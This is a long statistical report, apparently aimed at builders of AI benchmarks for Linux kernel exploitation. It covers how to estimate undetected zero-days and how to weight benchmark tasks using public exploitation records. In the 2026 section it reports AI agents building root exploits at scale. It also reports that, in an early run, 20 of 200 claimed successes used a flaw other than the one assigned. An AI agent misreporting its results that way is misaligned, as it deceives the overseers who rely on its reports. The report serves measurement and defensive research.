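That calculation also assumed the detection rates were known. Suppose the record contains one server case and the builder has to guess the server detection rate. A guess of 1% implies 100 server cases and a guess of 4% implies 25, so the estimated server share is either 67% or 33%. The builder can't tell from the record which guess is better, because if 50 server cases were in use, detecting one would be unsurprising at either rate.

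Heavy weights also magnify mistakes in the table. If the only server case turns out to be an n-day, the estimate falls by 50 cases. Several Linux entries in CISA's catalogue have no dated attack, so this could easily happen.

### Estimating a hidden total from overlap

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total without knowing the detection rates in advance. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

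With two investigators in place of two catches, let n₁ and n₂ be the number of cases each one finds, and m the number that both find. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The Chapman version has less bias in small samples and gives an answer even when there is no overlap:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

The obvious candidates for the two samples are the most successful finders of 2019, Lecigne with seven credits and Kaspersky with four. Stone's lists of their finds have no vulnerability in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 28 divided by zero, which is undefined. The Chapman estimate is 8 × 5 ÷ 1 − 1 = 39 vulnerabilities.

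The Chapman estimate of 39 is too unstable to show that the world detected about half of that year's zero-days, 20 of which are known. A single shared credit would have cut the estimate to 19, fewer than the number already known.

Neither result is meaningful, because public credits rarely show an overlap even when one exists. An advisory usually names only one finder. For example, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock* that Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, within days of each other. OpenSSL's own list credits only Mehta.

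Disclosure also prevents a second team from later recording the same flaw as a zero-day. A captured animal is released and can be caught again, but a detected zero-day gets a patch and a public identifier. If Kaspersky had found one of Lecigne's exploits a month after the patch, it would have recorded an attack on a known flaw. Two teams could therefore each be capable of finding every zero-day in use and still share no credits.

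The method also assumes that the observers work independently and search the same population. But investigators pass leads to one another, as Amnesty's lab did with TAG. A shared lead can bring both teams to the same zero-day or prompt one to leave the case to the other. Teams that look in different places will share few finds, however many zero-days there are. Lecigne's finds covered four platforms, whereas three of Kaspersky's four were in Win32k. One team's finds may also be connected to each other. According to Stone, two of Lecigne's seven were variants of the same Internet Explorer flaw, used by the same attacker.

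### A backward search that avoids some of these problems

Stored records allow a fairer calculation. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They started with publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows programs, and identified the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software had linked to each one. Then they searched old download records to see when those files had first appeared. They counted a zero-day attack if someone had downloaded a file before the vulnerability became public.

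The search found 18 zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. It started from disclosed vulnerabilities and worked backwards through saved data, so it could find a vulnerability a second time even after disclosure.

Symantec's analysts had separately listed 43 zero-days for the same years. About seven appear on both lists, though Bilge and Dumitras give the overlap only as rough yearly averages. With those numbers, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator gives a total of about 111 and the Chapman estimator about 104. The two lists together contain about 54, so roughly half of the zero-days would be missing from both. Bilge and Dumitras suggested there might be more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

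The estimate could be too low or too high. Both lists came from one company, and if the analysts and the automated search depended on the same customers, the overlap between the lists would be too large and the total too low. The automated search missed web attacks, targeted attacks and exploits that weren't executable files. If the analysts were especially good at finding those, the overlap would be too small and the total too high. The estimate also leaves out any vulnerability that never became public, because the search had to start from a public one.

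The same data give a rough estimate of the model's combined probability of detection and disclosure. Seven of the 18 zero-days, or 39%, were already known as zero-days before the search. That rate applies to attacks that used executable files against Windows users more than a decade ago. It is probably too high even for those attacks, because the sample excludes flaws that stayed secret. The data don't support an estimate for phones or Linux servers.

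Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. If attacks on Linux servers were equally rare and hit machines at random, 10,000 servers with kernel monitoring would include fewer than one victim per zero-day on average. An operator who found no attacks on those servers would learn little about how many zero-days were in use.

A kernel version of this study would need a large store of crash logs or process records that researchers could search each time a kernel flaw became public. Phone makers and cloud companies are the most likely to have such records.

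### What a private collection of exploits can show

The best outside evidence on hidden exploits comes from a private group that shared its collection with RAND. Ablon's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examines 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities, which the group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. RAND code-named the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a nation-state.

RAND's researchers estimated that a vulnerability stays out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. Many in the collection they studied were still secret, so an average of only those that had become public would have been too short. They used Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical statistics that allows for patients who are still alive when a study ends. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

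They also measured the collision rate, the percentage of vulnerabilities in the stockpile that somebody else found and made public within a given time. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals, removed the vulnerabilities that had become public by the end of each one, and took the median percentage. The rate was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 5.7% for one-year intervals, and 40% when they treated all 14 years as a single interval.

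These figures can limit the detection probability only with an assumption about how many of the exploits were in use. The collision rate covers every way an outsider might publish a flaw, including by reading the code. If attackers had been using every exploit in the collection, the typical chance that someone would catch one and publish it could hardly have been above 5.7% a year, or about 16% over three years of use. But Ablon doesn't give the number in use. If most of the exploits were idle, investigators could have been catching the active ones much more often.

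The collection also shows what one capable group chose to work on. It contained 55 exploits for Microsoft products, 39 for Linux and 14 for Apple products. Project Zero's list had a single Linux zero-day from mid-2014 to the end of 2021. The periods differ, and an exploit in a collection may never reach a victim. Ablon also doesn't separate kernel flaws or servers from the rest of Linux. Still, the 39 exploits suggest that the group had considerable interest in attacking Linux, which somewhat weakens the view that public Linux cases are scarce because attackers aren't interested.

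The collection can also be used to check Stone's suspicion that public lists contain too few logic flaws. RAND's researchers put 67 of the 207 vulnerabilities, or 32%, in a "logic" category. In Stone's 2021 data, everything other than memory corruption made up 33%. RAND's category includes 20 race conditions, and without them its share falls to 23%. The categories and years differ too much for a close comparison, but the private collection provides no clear evidence that many logic flaws are going undetected.

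Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. She would have preferred to compare several private ones, because the overlap between two groups of attackers is still unknown.

### How often people find the same bug

Studies of rediscovery measure how often separate people find the same vulnerability. Herr and colleagues examined serious flaws in Android, Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, as well as medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw before its fix became public. This happened to 340 of 2,679 vulnerabilities, or 12.7%. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

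These numbers probably understate rediscovery among people who report bugs. Few people report a flaw once a fix is out, and open-source projects might publish a fix within seven days, according to someone connected with OpenSSL who spoke to the researchers. Records can also omit a second finder, as with Heartbleed.

Rediscovery rates also vary with the kind of flaw. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported to it but 28.1% of those in the next tier. Gaynor expects more rediscovery in parts of a system that every attacker has to get past, such as a browser's sandbox, than across a whole product. A graphics driver that ordinary phone apps can reach is probably another such part, so an average rate for all of Android may be too low for the kernel flaws most useful to attackers.

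Rediscovery rates don't put a bound on the share of attackers' zero-days that investigators detect, because both finders of a flaw may be researchers who have never seen an attack. A low rate can mean that a product has very many flaws or that its flaws are hard to find, and Ablon notes that her low rates fit both explanations.

In the July 2017 version of the study, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the vulnerabilities that the US National Security Agency was using. They suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the US government was keeping secret. That figure would have been very useful for estimating a hidden total. But in October they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox, after finding that some duplicates weren't independent reports, and removed a thought experiment about intelligence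 agencies' vulnerabilities. The claim about a third of zero-days is also missing from the revised summary, so a benchmark builder shouldn't rely on it.

Rediscovery on Linux may also have become more common since then. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, sees different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. He was responding to an argument that language models had made bugs much easier to find. If attackers' secret flaws now become public sooner, RAND's average lifespan of 6.9 years could be too high for current kernels.

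### Leaks, prices and predicted exploitation

Leaked arsenals are closer to the right data for the model because they don't depend on detection. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious vulnerabilities in the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA tools. One had already been discovered in real attacks and patched, which gives a rate of 20%.

The NSA leak doesn't provide a usable rate, because five cases are compatible with almost any rate from below 1% to about 70%. Herr and colleagues also advise scepticism because nobody knows what part of the NSA's stock had leaked. They treat the known case as a rediscovery by another party, so the attacks that revealed it may not have been the NSA's.

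Leaks and late discoveries also show that the detection probability depends on how long one waits. Gaynor describes Trident, a chain of iPhone exploits that investigators caught attackers using against iOS 9. Its code showed that it was designed to work on versions as old as iOS 7. If attackers did use it that early, a count made at the time would have missed it. For the same reason, recent years in any table will show too few exploits, even if investigators are as good at finding them as before.

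Broker prices give no bound on the number of exploits in use. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of $5,000 to $500,000 for a new vulnerability. RAND's press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), attributes most of the price to an exploit's value, short supply and other factors rather than to the labour of making it. One exploit can also serve many customers, so even complete sales figures would not show how many different vulnerabilities attackers were using.

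Some recent statistical work tries to estimate how much exploitation the public lists leave out. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). This system gives each published vulnerability a probability that somebody will observe its exploitation within the next 30 days. Mell and Spring take the past scores for a vulnerability, one for each 30-day period, and work out the chance that at least one period included observed exploitation:

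probability of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the scores for the successive periods. The combined probability can be high even when every score is low. For a flaw in a WordPress plug-in, it was 70%, though no score was above 16%.

Adding up the probabilities for a group of vulnerabilities gives the expected number with observed exploitation. For the 66,125 vulnerabilities published from March 2023 to mid-January 2025, the sum was 1,006, or 1.5%. Mell and Spring treat this sum as a lower bound, which can help test whether a catalogue such as KEV is complete. Several hundred vulnerabilities had a probability close to 100%, and many of those were missing from the lists Mell and Spring checked.

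This method addresses gaps in the lists, but not attacks that nobody sees. EPSS is trained on exploitation that security companies' sensors have detected, and Mell and Spring write that "we cannot measure what we cannot see". They also say that their margin of error is unknown and warn that the equation could magnify small errors if the periods aren't independent. The scores mostly concern n-days because they begin only when a vulnerability has a public identifier. A builder could use the method to find Linux kernel flaws that may be worth including in a coverage check, but not to estimate how many kernel zero-days went undetected.

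### Bounds under stated assumptions

The outside evidence doesn't supply a detection rate for Linux servers. A builder can still choose a range of rates that seems credible, calculate the server share at each end, and publish the resulting range of shares with the assumptions behind it. Economists call this partial identification. Charles Manski, the economist most closely associated with it, stresses that stronger assumptions narrow the answer but make it less believable.

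Take a record of 10 phone cases and 1 server case. Assume that investigators detect 20% of phone cases, that they detect somewhere between 1% and 20% of server cases, and that they disclose both kinds equally often. The phone total is then 50, and the server share depends on the server rate as follows:

| Assumed server detection rate | Implied server cases | Server share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
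| 20% | 5 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 17% |
| 4% | 25 | 33% |
| 2% | 50 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 67% |

The server share lies between 9% and 67%. This range is not a confidence interval, and no value inside it, including the midpoint, is more likely than another unless the builder has further evidence. The range also does not account for chance variation in the counts, which needs a separate interval.

The lower end of the range, 9%, assumes that investigators are no better at catching server exploits than phone exploits. That is reasonable, because they put much more work into a suspicious phone than into a server that has crashed. The upper end, 67%, assumes a 1% detection rate for server exploits, and there is no data behind that rate. If 0.5% is also possible, the upper end rises to 80%.

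The phone detection rate is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and both rates vary independently, the server share ranges from 5% to 80%. But the 5% figure requires investigators to detect 10% of phone cases and 20% of server cases, which contradicts the judgement that phones are watched at least as closely as servers. Requiring the phone rate to be at least as high as the server rate brings the lower end back to 9%. An assumption about which rate is higher can therefore be more useful than a guess at either rate, and it is easier to defend.

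A builder can also work out how unequal detection would have to be to change the decision. With 10 phone cases and 1 server case on record, servers account for more than half of the true total only if a phone case is more than ten times as likely as a server case to reach the list. Readers who find a tenfold difference implausible can conclude that phones are the larger group without agreeing on any particular detection rate. Otherwise, the question remains open.

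Analysts can account for differences in disclosure by multiplying each stratum's detection rate by its disclosure rate. If investigators detect 4% of server cases but publicly label only half of those as exploited, the combined rate is 2%. This matters for edge devices, where Charrier and colleagues already expect their count to be too low because of poor detection. A vendor that fixes exploited flaws without disclosing the exploitation would lower the count further.

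The range is even less informative for the actual kernel cases. The table for 2022 to 2025 and the three USB driver flaws that Amnesty's lab traced give 14 phone cases and no confirmed server case. Three Linux flaws from CISA's catalogue are candidates, but their attacks are undated. If all three were server zero-days, and phone cases were between 1 and 20 times as likely as server cases to reach the list, the server share would be between 18% and 81%. If none of them was, the estimate would be zero at every detection rate, and the builder would need an upper limit that allows for cases missed by chance.

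So the public record puts almost no limit on the server share, and a better guess at the detection rates wouldn't be enough to narrow it. The builder would also need to know when attackers first used the three candidate flaws. CISA or the affected companies may be able to establish those dates from unpublished evidence.

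## Putting intervals on small counts and comparing years

The record for 2022 to 2025 contains 14 kernel cases on phones and no confirmed case on a Linux server. The rate for servers could still be above zero, because a low rate will often produce no cases in four years. An interval shows how high the rate could be before seeing no cases would be surprising. Similar calculations show how much a count can change between two years by chance alone.

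### What an interval means for a list of all known cases

Pollsters report a margin of error because they question only some voters. A table of kernel zero-days is meant to contain every known case, so if five of its seven Android cases for 2021 are in graphics (GPU) drivers, that share of the known cases needs no interval.

Builders need an interval when they use the table to estimate how many cases to expect in a similar year. Every count depends partly on luck, such as whether an exploit crashes a phone or an activist asks for help, so the same behaviour by attackers and investigators could produce five cases in one year and nine in the next. Statisticians assume an underlying rate of detected and disclosed cases, and the interval gives the rates that fit the count reasonably well. It doesn't cover attacks that nobody noticed.

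If cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing no cases is e⁻ᵐ. This falls to 2.5% when m is about 3.7, so 3.7 is the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of zero. For a higher count, the upper end is the value of m that gives a 2.5% chance of a count that low or lower, and the lower end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of a count that high or higher.

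| Known cases | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |

The expected number of recorded Linux server cases over the four years could therefore be as high as 3.7. If server and phone cases were equally likely to reach the list, the server share could be as high as 21% (3.7 server cases to 14 phone cases). If phone cases were 20 times as likely to reach it, the share could be as high as 84%. The lower end is zero either way. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the chance error in the 14 phone cases.

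### Shares of a small total

A share needs a different formula because the total is fixed and only the way it divides is uncertain. In 2021, 5 of the 7 Android cases were in GPU drivers, and the exact binomial interval for that share runs from 29% to 96%. GPU drivers may account for anywhere from less than a third to almost all of the Android kernel zero-days that become known. Using the table's 71% as a weight would ignore this uncertainty.

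Empty strata cause a further problem. Suppose the builder divides the Android cases into GPU drivers, upstream Linux and other phone drivers, with counts of 5, 2 and 0. The raw share of the last group is zero, so tasks in that group would get no weight at all. Bayesian estimation avoids this by combining the counts with a prior, a statement of what the builder believed before seeing them. A common choice for shares is a Dirichlet prior of one half per stratum, which works like adding half a case to each group:

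- GPU drivers: 5.5 ÷ 8.5 = 65%
- upstream Linux: 2.5 ÷ 8.5 = 29%
- other phone drivers: 0.5 ÷ 8.5 = 6%

The empty group has no recorded cases, so its 6% comes entirely from the prior, which adds half a case to each group. Adding a whole case instead would make it 10%, and adding a tenth of a case would make it 1.4%. Splitting the empty group into three (say, drivers for signal processors, image decoding and AI chips) would raise the combined share to 16%, because each of the three would get its own half case.

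A builder who uses this method should publish the prior and show the result with at least one other prior. The range matters more than the average. With the half-case prior, the 95% range for the empty group runs from almost zero to about 28%. Later evidence suggests that the upper part of that range is realistic, since other phone drivers accounted for 3 of the 11 cases (27%) in the first version of the table for 2022 to 2025.

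### Vulnerabilities that arrive together

The Poisson and binomial formulas assume that cases are independent. Exploit chains violate this assumption because an investigator who recovers one chain may add several vulnerabilities to the count at once.

Fifteen independent vulnerabilities give a 95% interval of 8.4 to 24.7. If the same fifteen came from five chains of three, chance affects the number of chains rather than the number of individual vulnerabilities. The interval for five chains is 1.6 to 11.7, and multiplying by three gives about 4.9 to 35 vulnerabilities, an interval nearly twice as wide.

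Clustering affects some platforms much more than others. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a GTIG estimate that about 90% of chains with several zero-days target mobile devices. Applying the simple formula to every platform will therefore overstate precision most for the phone figures. A smaller effect remains when only kernel cases are counted.

Of the 14 phone cases, three belong to the Samsung chain from December 2022, and three are the USB flaws that Amnesty's lab traced to a single company's product. The other eight are separate as far as anyone knows, which makes ten clusters. Upstream Linux accounts for 5 of the 14 cases, or 36%. The standard error of that share is about 13 percentage points if all 14 cases are independent, and about 17 if only the ten clusters are.

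Resampling by cluster is a practical way to get a rough interval. The builder draws ten clusters at random from the ten in the table, allowing repeats, and calculates upstream Linux's share of the draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. About 35% of the draws will leave out the USB flaws, so the interval reflects how heavily the estimate depends on one lab's work. If the table records campaigns, it is often better to cluster by campaign, since one operation can involve several chains.

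If five chains each contain three vulnerabilities, every resample of five chains contains fifteen, so resampling alone can't give an interval for the total. The number of chains must also vary, for instance by being drawn from a Poisson distribution. Resampling also can't put a case into an empty stratum, so an empty stratum still needs the Poisson limit of 3.7 or an explicit prior.

### Testing a change between two years

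GTIG counted 9 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2024 and 15 in 2025. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the 24 cases was equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty-four tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 9 about 31% of the time (two-sided p = 0.31), so the counts give no good reason to believe that the rate changed.

The comparison also gives no good reason to believe that the rate stayed the same. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.7 to 4.3, so the 2025 rate could have been 30% lower or more than four times as high. Clustering weakens the evidence further. Charrier and colleagues don't say how many chains the 15 vulnerabilities came from, so the number of attacks could have fallen while the number of vulnerabilities rose.

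The earlier fall, from 17 mobile zero-days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, has a p-value of about 0.17. A constant rate could easily produce a series of 17, 9 and 15, so the fall and recovery don't need an explanation, though the ones GTIG gives, such as longer chains and more complete discoveries, may all be right. The rise in GTIG's overall total from 78 to 90 is no stronger evidence of a change (p about 0.40).

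Choosing which change to test after looking at the data makes chance findings more likely. If nothing has changed and a builder tests ten independent strata, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 40%. Writing down the planned comparisons before opening the new year's data helps.

### The jump from 2020 to 2021

Project Zero's total rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. With a constant rate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 times in 10,000. Even if cases were clustered, with every discovery adding two, the comparison would be roughly 13 against 29 and the p-value still about 0.02.

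So something changed, but the test can't show whether it was the number of attacks, their detection or their disclosure. Stone considers better detection and disclosure the main explanation, although she also thinks attackers had been investing steadily more in zero-days.

Apple began labeling exploited vulnerabilities in its security advisories in November 2020, and Android followed in January 2021. Anonymous reporters supplied at least 12 of the 2021 cases, seven at Apple and five at Android. Stone argues that people who didn't want credit were unlikely to announce the attacks themselves, so without the labels the public would probably never have heard of these 12.

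Removing the newly labelled cases leaves 46, and the rise from 25 to 46 still has a p-value of about 0.02. The new labels therefore explain around a third of the increase, and the rest is hard to attribute to chance. Vendors' discoveries in their own products also grew by 12 that year, from 5 to 17. If no case belongs to both groups, together they cover 24 of the 33 extra cases. The vendor discoveries are weaker evidence of better detection than the labels are, because vendors would also find more attacks if there were more to find.

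Stone's chart shows 3 zero-days for Apple and Android combined in 2020 and 20 in 2021, an increase far too large to attribute to chance. The labels account for most of that increase. Without the anonymous reports, the count would have risen from 3 to 8, which has a p-value of about 0.23.

The Android kernel record is even more fragile. It went from no cases in 2020 to seven in 2021, and the p-value is about 0.02 even though the 95% intervals for 0 and 7 overlap. Builders who treat overlapping intervals as a test will miss real differences. At least five of the seven cases were anonymous. Without the labels there might have been two, and a rise from zero to two is unremarkable. A builder who read the 2021 figure as the start of a wave of attacks on Android GPU drivers would be relying largely on a change in how Google wrote its bulletins.

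Significant falls are just as hard to interpret. Stone's review of 2022 reported 41 zero-days, down from a revised 69 for 2021. Stone writes that better security can raise or lower the count. Faster detection, for instance, forces attackers to use more zero-days, while fewer exploitable bugs leave them with fewer to use. Worse security can also lower the count, because attackers don't need a zero-day if phishing or an old flaw works. She thought both security improvements and failures, including slower detection, had contributed to the drop.

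### Totals that grow after publication

The size of the fall to 41 in 2022 also depends on when the 2021 total was counted. Stone first published a total of 58 for 2021, and it had reached 69 by July 2023. Comparing 69 with 41 gives a p-value of about 0.01, but the 2021 figure includes an extra year in which old attacks could come to light. Comparing the first published totals, 58 and 41, gives about 0.11, which is much weaker evidence of a real fall.

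GTIG's totals have changed less. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 97 for that year. GTIG's next review gave 98, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and the review of 2025 gave 100.

| Year and series | First published total | Later totals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Project Zero | 58 | 69 |
| 2023, GTIG and its predecessors | 97 | 98, then 100 |
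| 2024, GTIG | 75 | 78 |
| 2025, GTIG | 90 | None yet |

If the 2025 total grows as the 2024 total did in its first year, it will reach about 94. If it grows as much as Project Zero's 2021 total, it will reach 107 and become the highest in the table. Comparing the newest year with older ones is therefore biased towards showing a fall. Using first published totals for every year removes most of this bias.

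Revisions may also lower a year's count. Stone and Sadowski called 2021 the record year, with 106 zero-days in the joint count by TAG and Mandiant. Two years later, Charrier and colleagues called 2023's total of 100 the record and wrote that yearly totals since 2021 had stayed between 60 and 100. GTIG must have lowered the 2021 figure or left it out of the comparison, but Charrier and colleagues don't explain which.

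The two Google series also differ widely. The joint count has 106 cases for 2021 and 63 for 2022, compared with 69 and 41 in Project Zero's count, so it is about 54% higher in both years. Two years are weak evidence for a constant ratio, and nothing suggests that the same ratio holds for kernel cases, so multiplying the older series by 1.54 would not be a reliable way to join the two.

Changing a kernel table by one case can matter more than changing the yearly total by ten. For example, researchers later added CVE-2021-25369, an information leak in a Samsung kernel component, to the 2021 cases. If it belongs with the other phone drivers, the Android counts change from 5, 2 and 0 to 5, 2 and 1. With the half-case prior, that group's estimated share rises from 6% to 16%. Whoever maintains the table should rerun the calculation after each update.

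### When to pool years

Pooling years narrows the interval on a small count, but the gain is real only if the underlying rate stayed about the same throughout. A single year with seven cases gives an interval of 2.8 to 14.4. Five such years give 35 cases and an interval of 4.9 to 9.7 a year, which is less than half as wide.

The labelling change is one break that makes pooling misleading. Project Zero recorded one Android zero-day from mid-2014 to the end of 2020 and seven in 2021. The pooled average is about one a year, which describes neither period. Pooling also distorts comparisons between platforms, because Microsoft had labelled exploited flaws for years before Apple and Android did. In a table that begins in 2015, Windows's share of attacks would look larger partly because Microsoft was more open about them.

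Shares within a platform are safer to pool across years. Android's new labels applied to GPU drivers and the rest of the kernel at the same time, so they didn't necessarily change the ratio between the two. GPU drivers accounted for 5 of 7 Android kernel cases in 2021 and 6 of 11 in the first version of the table for 2022 to 2025. The combined share is 11 of 18, or 61%, with an exact interval of 36% to 83%. That is narrower than the 29% to 96% interval for 2021 alone, but still too wide to show whether GPU drivers are the majority. Adding the three USB flaws to the total lowers the GPU share to 52%.

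Eight of the 41 zero-days from 2022 were variants of zero-days that investigators had caught in the previous two years. Three of the pairs in Stone's list began with a 2021 case and are in components that the wide definition counts as kernel code (Win32k on Windows, IOMobileFrameBuffer on the iPhone and the Mali GPU driver on Android). A builder who pools 2021 and 2022 should put both members of a pair in the same cluster, because an attacker who reworks a known flaw hasn't chosen the target independently.

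For most kernel benchmarks, 2021 is a sensible first year, since both Apple and Android had begun labelling exploited vulnerabilities by then. The builder can check the result by leaving out one year at a time. If a stratum's share changes sharply when one year is omitted, the pooled interval is too narrow, and the benchmark report should give the range of results instead.

### 2026 as a possible break

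The year 2026 could be hard to compare with earlier ones because AI systems began finding many exploitable Linux kernel flaws and because several working exploits became public before users could get a patch.

The largest known search took place in mid-October, when OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the latest Linux kernel on machines with a common desktop distribution. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the AI agents selected about 7% of the code to audit and found 2,308 possible bugs in it. They reproduced 1,724 of these and built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. After grouping the exploits that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at 1.2 million dollars, or roughly 1,280 dollars per vulnerability.

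The figure comes from the company that built the model. Help Net Security reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 claimed successes used a flaw other than the one assigned, and that OpenAI then added an independent check. Outsiders can confirm part of the final result. Ten days into the work, developers had patched 61 of the flaws in the main Linux source, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Unless these groups overlap, the public couldn't yet examine the other 545 flaws.

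Smaller finds are consistent with this. Whittaker's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (2026) described GhostLock, a use-after-free that Nebula Security found with its AI tool. Later in July, Mascellino's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (2026) reported another use-after-free, in the code that schedules network traffic. In October, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had helped it build an exploit for CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in how Linux handles network connections. In a test environment, the exploit took over certain servers without a password. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) found no confirmed use in real attacks.

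None of these discoveries is an in-the-wild case. The 948 flaws outnumber the 14 phone cases by more than 60 to one, but they can't replace a count of the bugs that attackers use, because they measure how many exploitable bugs a well-funded search can find. Headlines that call such finds "zero-days" use the word in the kernelCTF sense.

The public exploits are closer to real attacks. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a pair of linked flaws in the kernel's networking code, to Linux maintainers on 30 April. iTnews reports that he had agreed to keep it secret until 12 May so that distributors could prepare patches. On 7 May an unknown third party published an exploit, and Kim released his own the same day. The Record quotes him as saying that "no patch or CVE exists" at that point. FOSS Force (2026) reported Fragnesia the following week, crediting it to William Bowling's team at V12-Security,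 and blamed AI-driven bug hunting for the run of flaws. The networking flaw whose exploit was public before a fix was merged followed in October. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it lay in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed.

Attackers used some of these flaws. Investigators documented the Fragnesia attacks on Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Techzine reported, without giving dates, that attackers had already exploited the first two flaws of the spring, apparently Copy Fail and Dirty Frag.

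Attackers may therefore be moving from zero-days to n-days, since reliable public exploits make secret ones less necessary. Charrier and colleagues already observed the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation shrinking in 2025, as groups linked to China appeared to get better at developing and sharing exploits. GTIG's explanation for the rise in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 fits the same pattern.

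This is still a conjecture for kernels, because nobody has published a count showing fewer kernel zero-days and more kernel n-days with detection held constant. The mechanism also fits Linux servers much better than phones, where almost all the known cases occurred. An exploit built for a desktop distribution won't necessarily work on a phone, and OpenAI's search probably didn't reach the GPU drivers that phone attackers favour. GTIG expects attackers to use AI too, both to find vulnerabilities and to develop exploits, which could give them more zero-days.

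The definition of a zero-day could reverse the apparent trend. If someone used Dirty Frag between 7 May and the release of a patch, it was a zero-day under GTIG's rule but not under Project Zero's. The same is true of any of the 299 flaws under public discussion that attackers use before the fix arrives. A year of leaked exploits could therefore raise GTIG's count and lower one based on Project Zero's rule, even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

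Faster discovery by defenders might also hide attacks. Stone observed in 2023 that researchers increasingly reported bugs that attackers turned out to be using, and that their reports helped to fix zero-days nobody had yet detected. If an attacker was already using one of OpenAI's 948 flaws, the patch will end its use as a secret exploit on updated machines, and no list will record it as a zero-day unless somebody finds traces of the earlier attacks. If this happens often, the count will fall for a reason unrelated to attackers' preference for n-days, and the overlap between public research and secret exploits will remain unknown.

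The 2026 kernel count alone is unlikely to settle any of this. Fourteen phone cases in four years is an average of 3.5 a year. If 2026 had none, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.09. It would take about ten cases, nearly three times the average, to bring the p-value below 0.05, and more if cases cluster. A halving or doubling of the true rate would most likely go undetected.

Dates would be more informative than totals. For each kernel flaw exploited in 2026, the builder can record when an exploit became public, when Linux and the affected product each had a fix, and when the first known attack took place. If attackers are moving towards n-days, attacks should cluster in the days after publication, and fewer should use undisclosed flaws. Until such data exist, it is safer to keep 2026 as a separate row and publish the weights both with and without it.

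## Weighting a kernel exploit benchmark and reporting the result

Changing how much each task counts can't make up for tasks that a benchmark lacks. Many of the Linux tasks in AI benchmarks come from kernelCTF, and none of its three targets is a phone. The 14 known cases of kernel exploitation in the wild from 2022 to 2025 all involved phones or devices with mobile graphics chips. Before choosing weights, a benchmark builder needs to know how much the kernelCTF tasks differ from these cases.

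### How kernelCTF differs from known attacks

Pu and colleagues sorted their 100 kernelCTF bugs by component and by type. The table compares them with the 14 phone cases, 11 of which have a known bug class. BPF is a Linux component that runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel.

| | kernelCTF bugs | Phone cases, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Networking, including packet filtering | 84 of 100 | 0 of 14 |
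| BPF | 7 of 100 | 0 of 14 |
| Phone GPU drivers | 0 of 100 | 6 of 14 |
| Other phone makers' and chip makers' drivers | 0 of 100 | 3 of 14 |
| Elsewhere in upstream Linux | 9 of 100 | 5 of 14 |
| Use-after-free or double free | 82 of 100 | 3 of 11 |
| Out-of-bounds access | 16 of 100 | 3 of 11 |

Chance can't explain the difference in components. If phone attackers' bugs had the same mix as kernelCTF's, each case would have an 84% chance of being in networking code, and 14 cases with no networking bug would almost never happen. A more likely reason is that a phone app and an ordinary server account can reach different parts of the kernel. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), a study of AI-built exploits for Android, notes that Android denies ordinary apps many of the interfaces that published Linux exploits rely on.

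The bug classes are harder to compare. The phone table lists one flaw only as a race condition, which Pu and colleagues might have classed by the memory error it causes. Three more phone cases have no known class. Even if all four were use-after-free flaws, that class would make up half of the phone cases, compared with 82% in kernelCTF.

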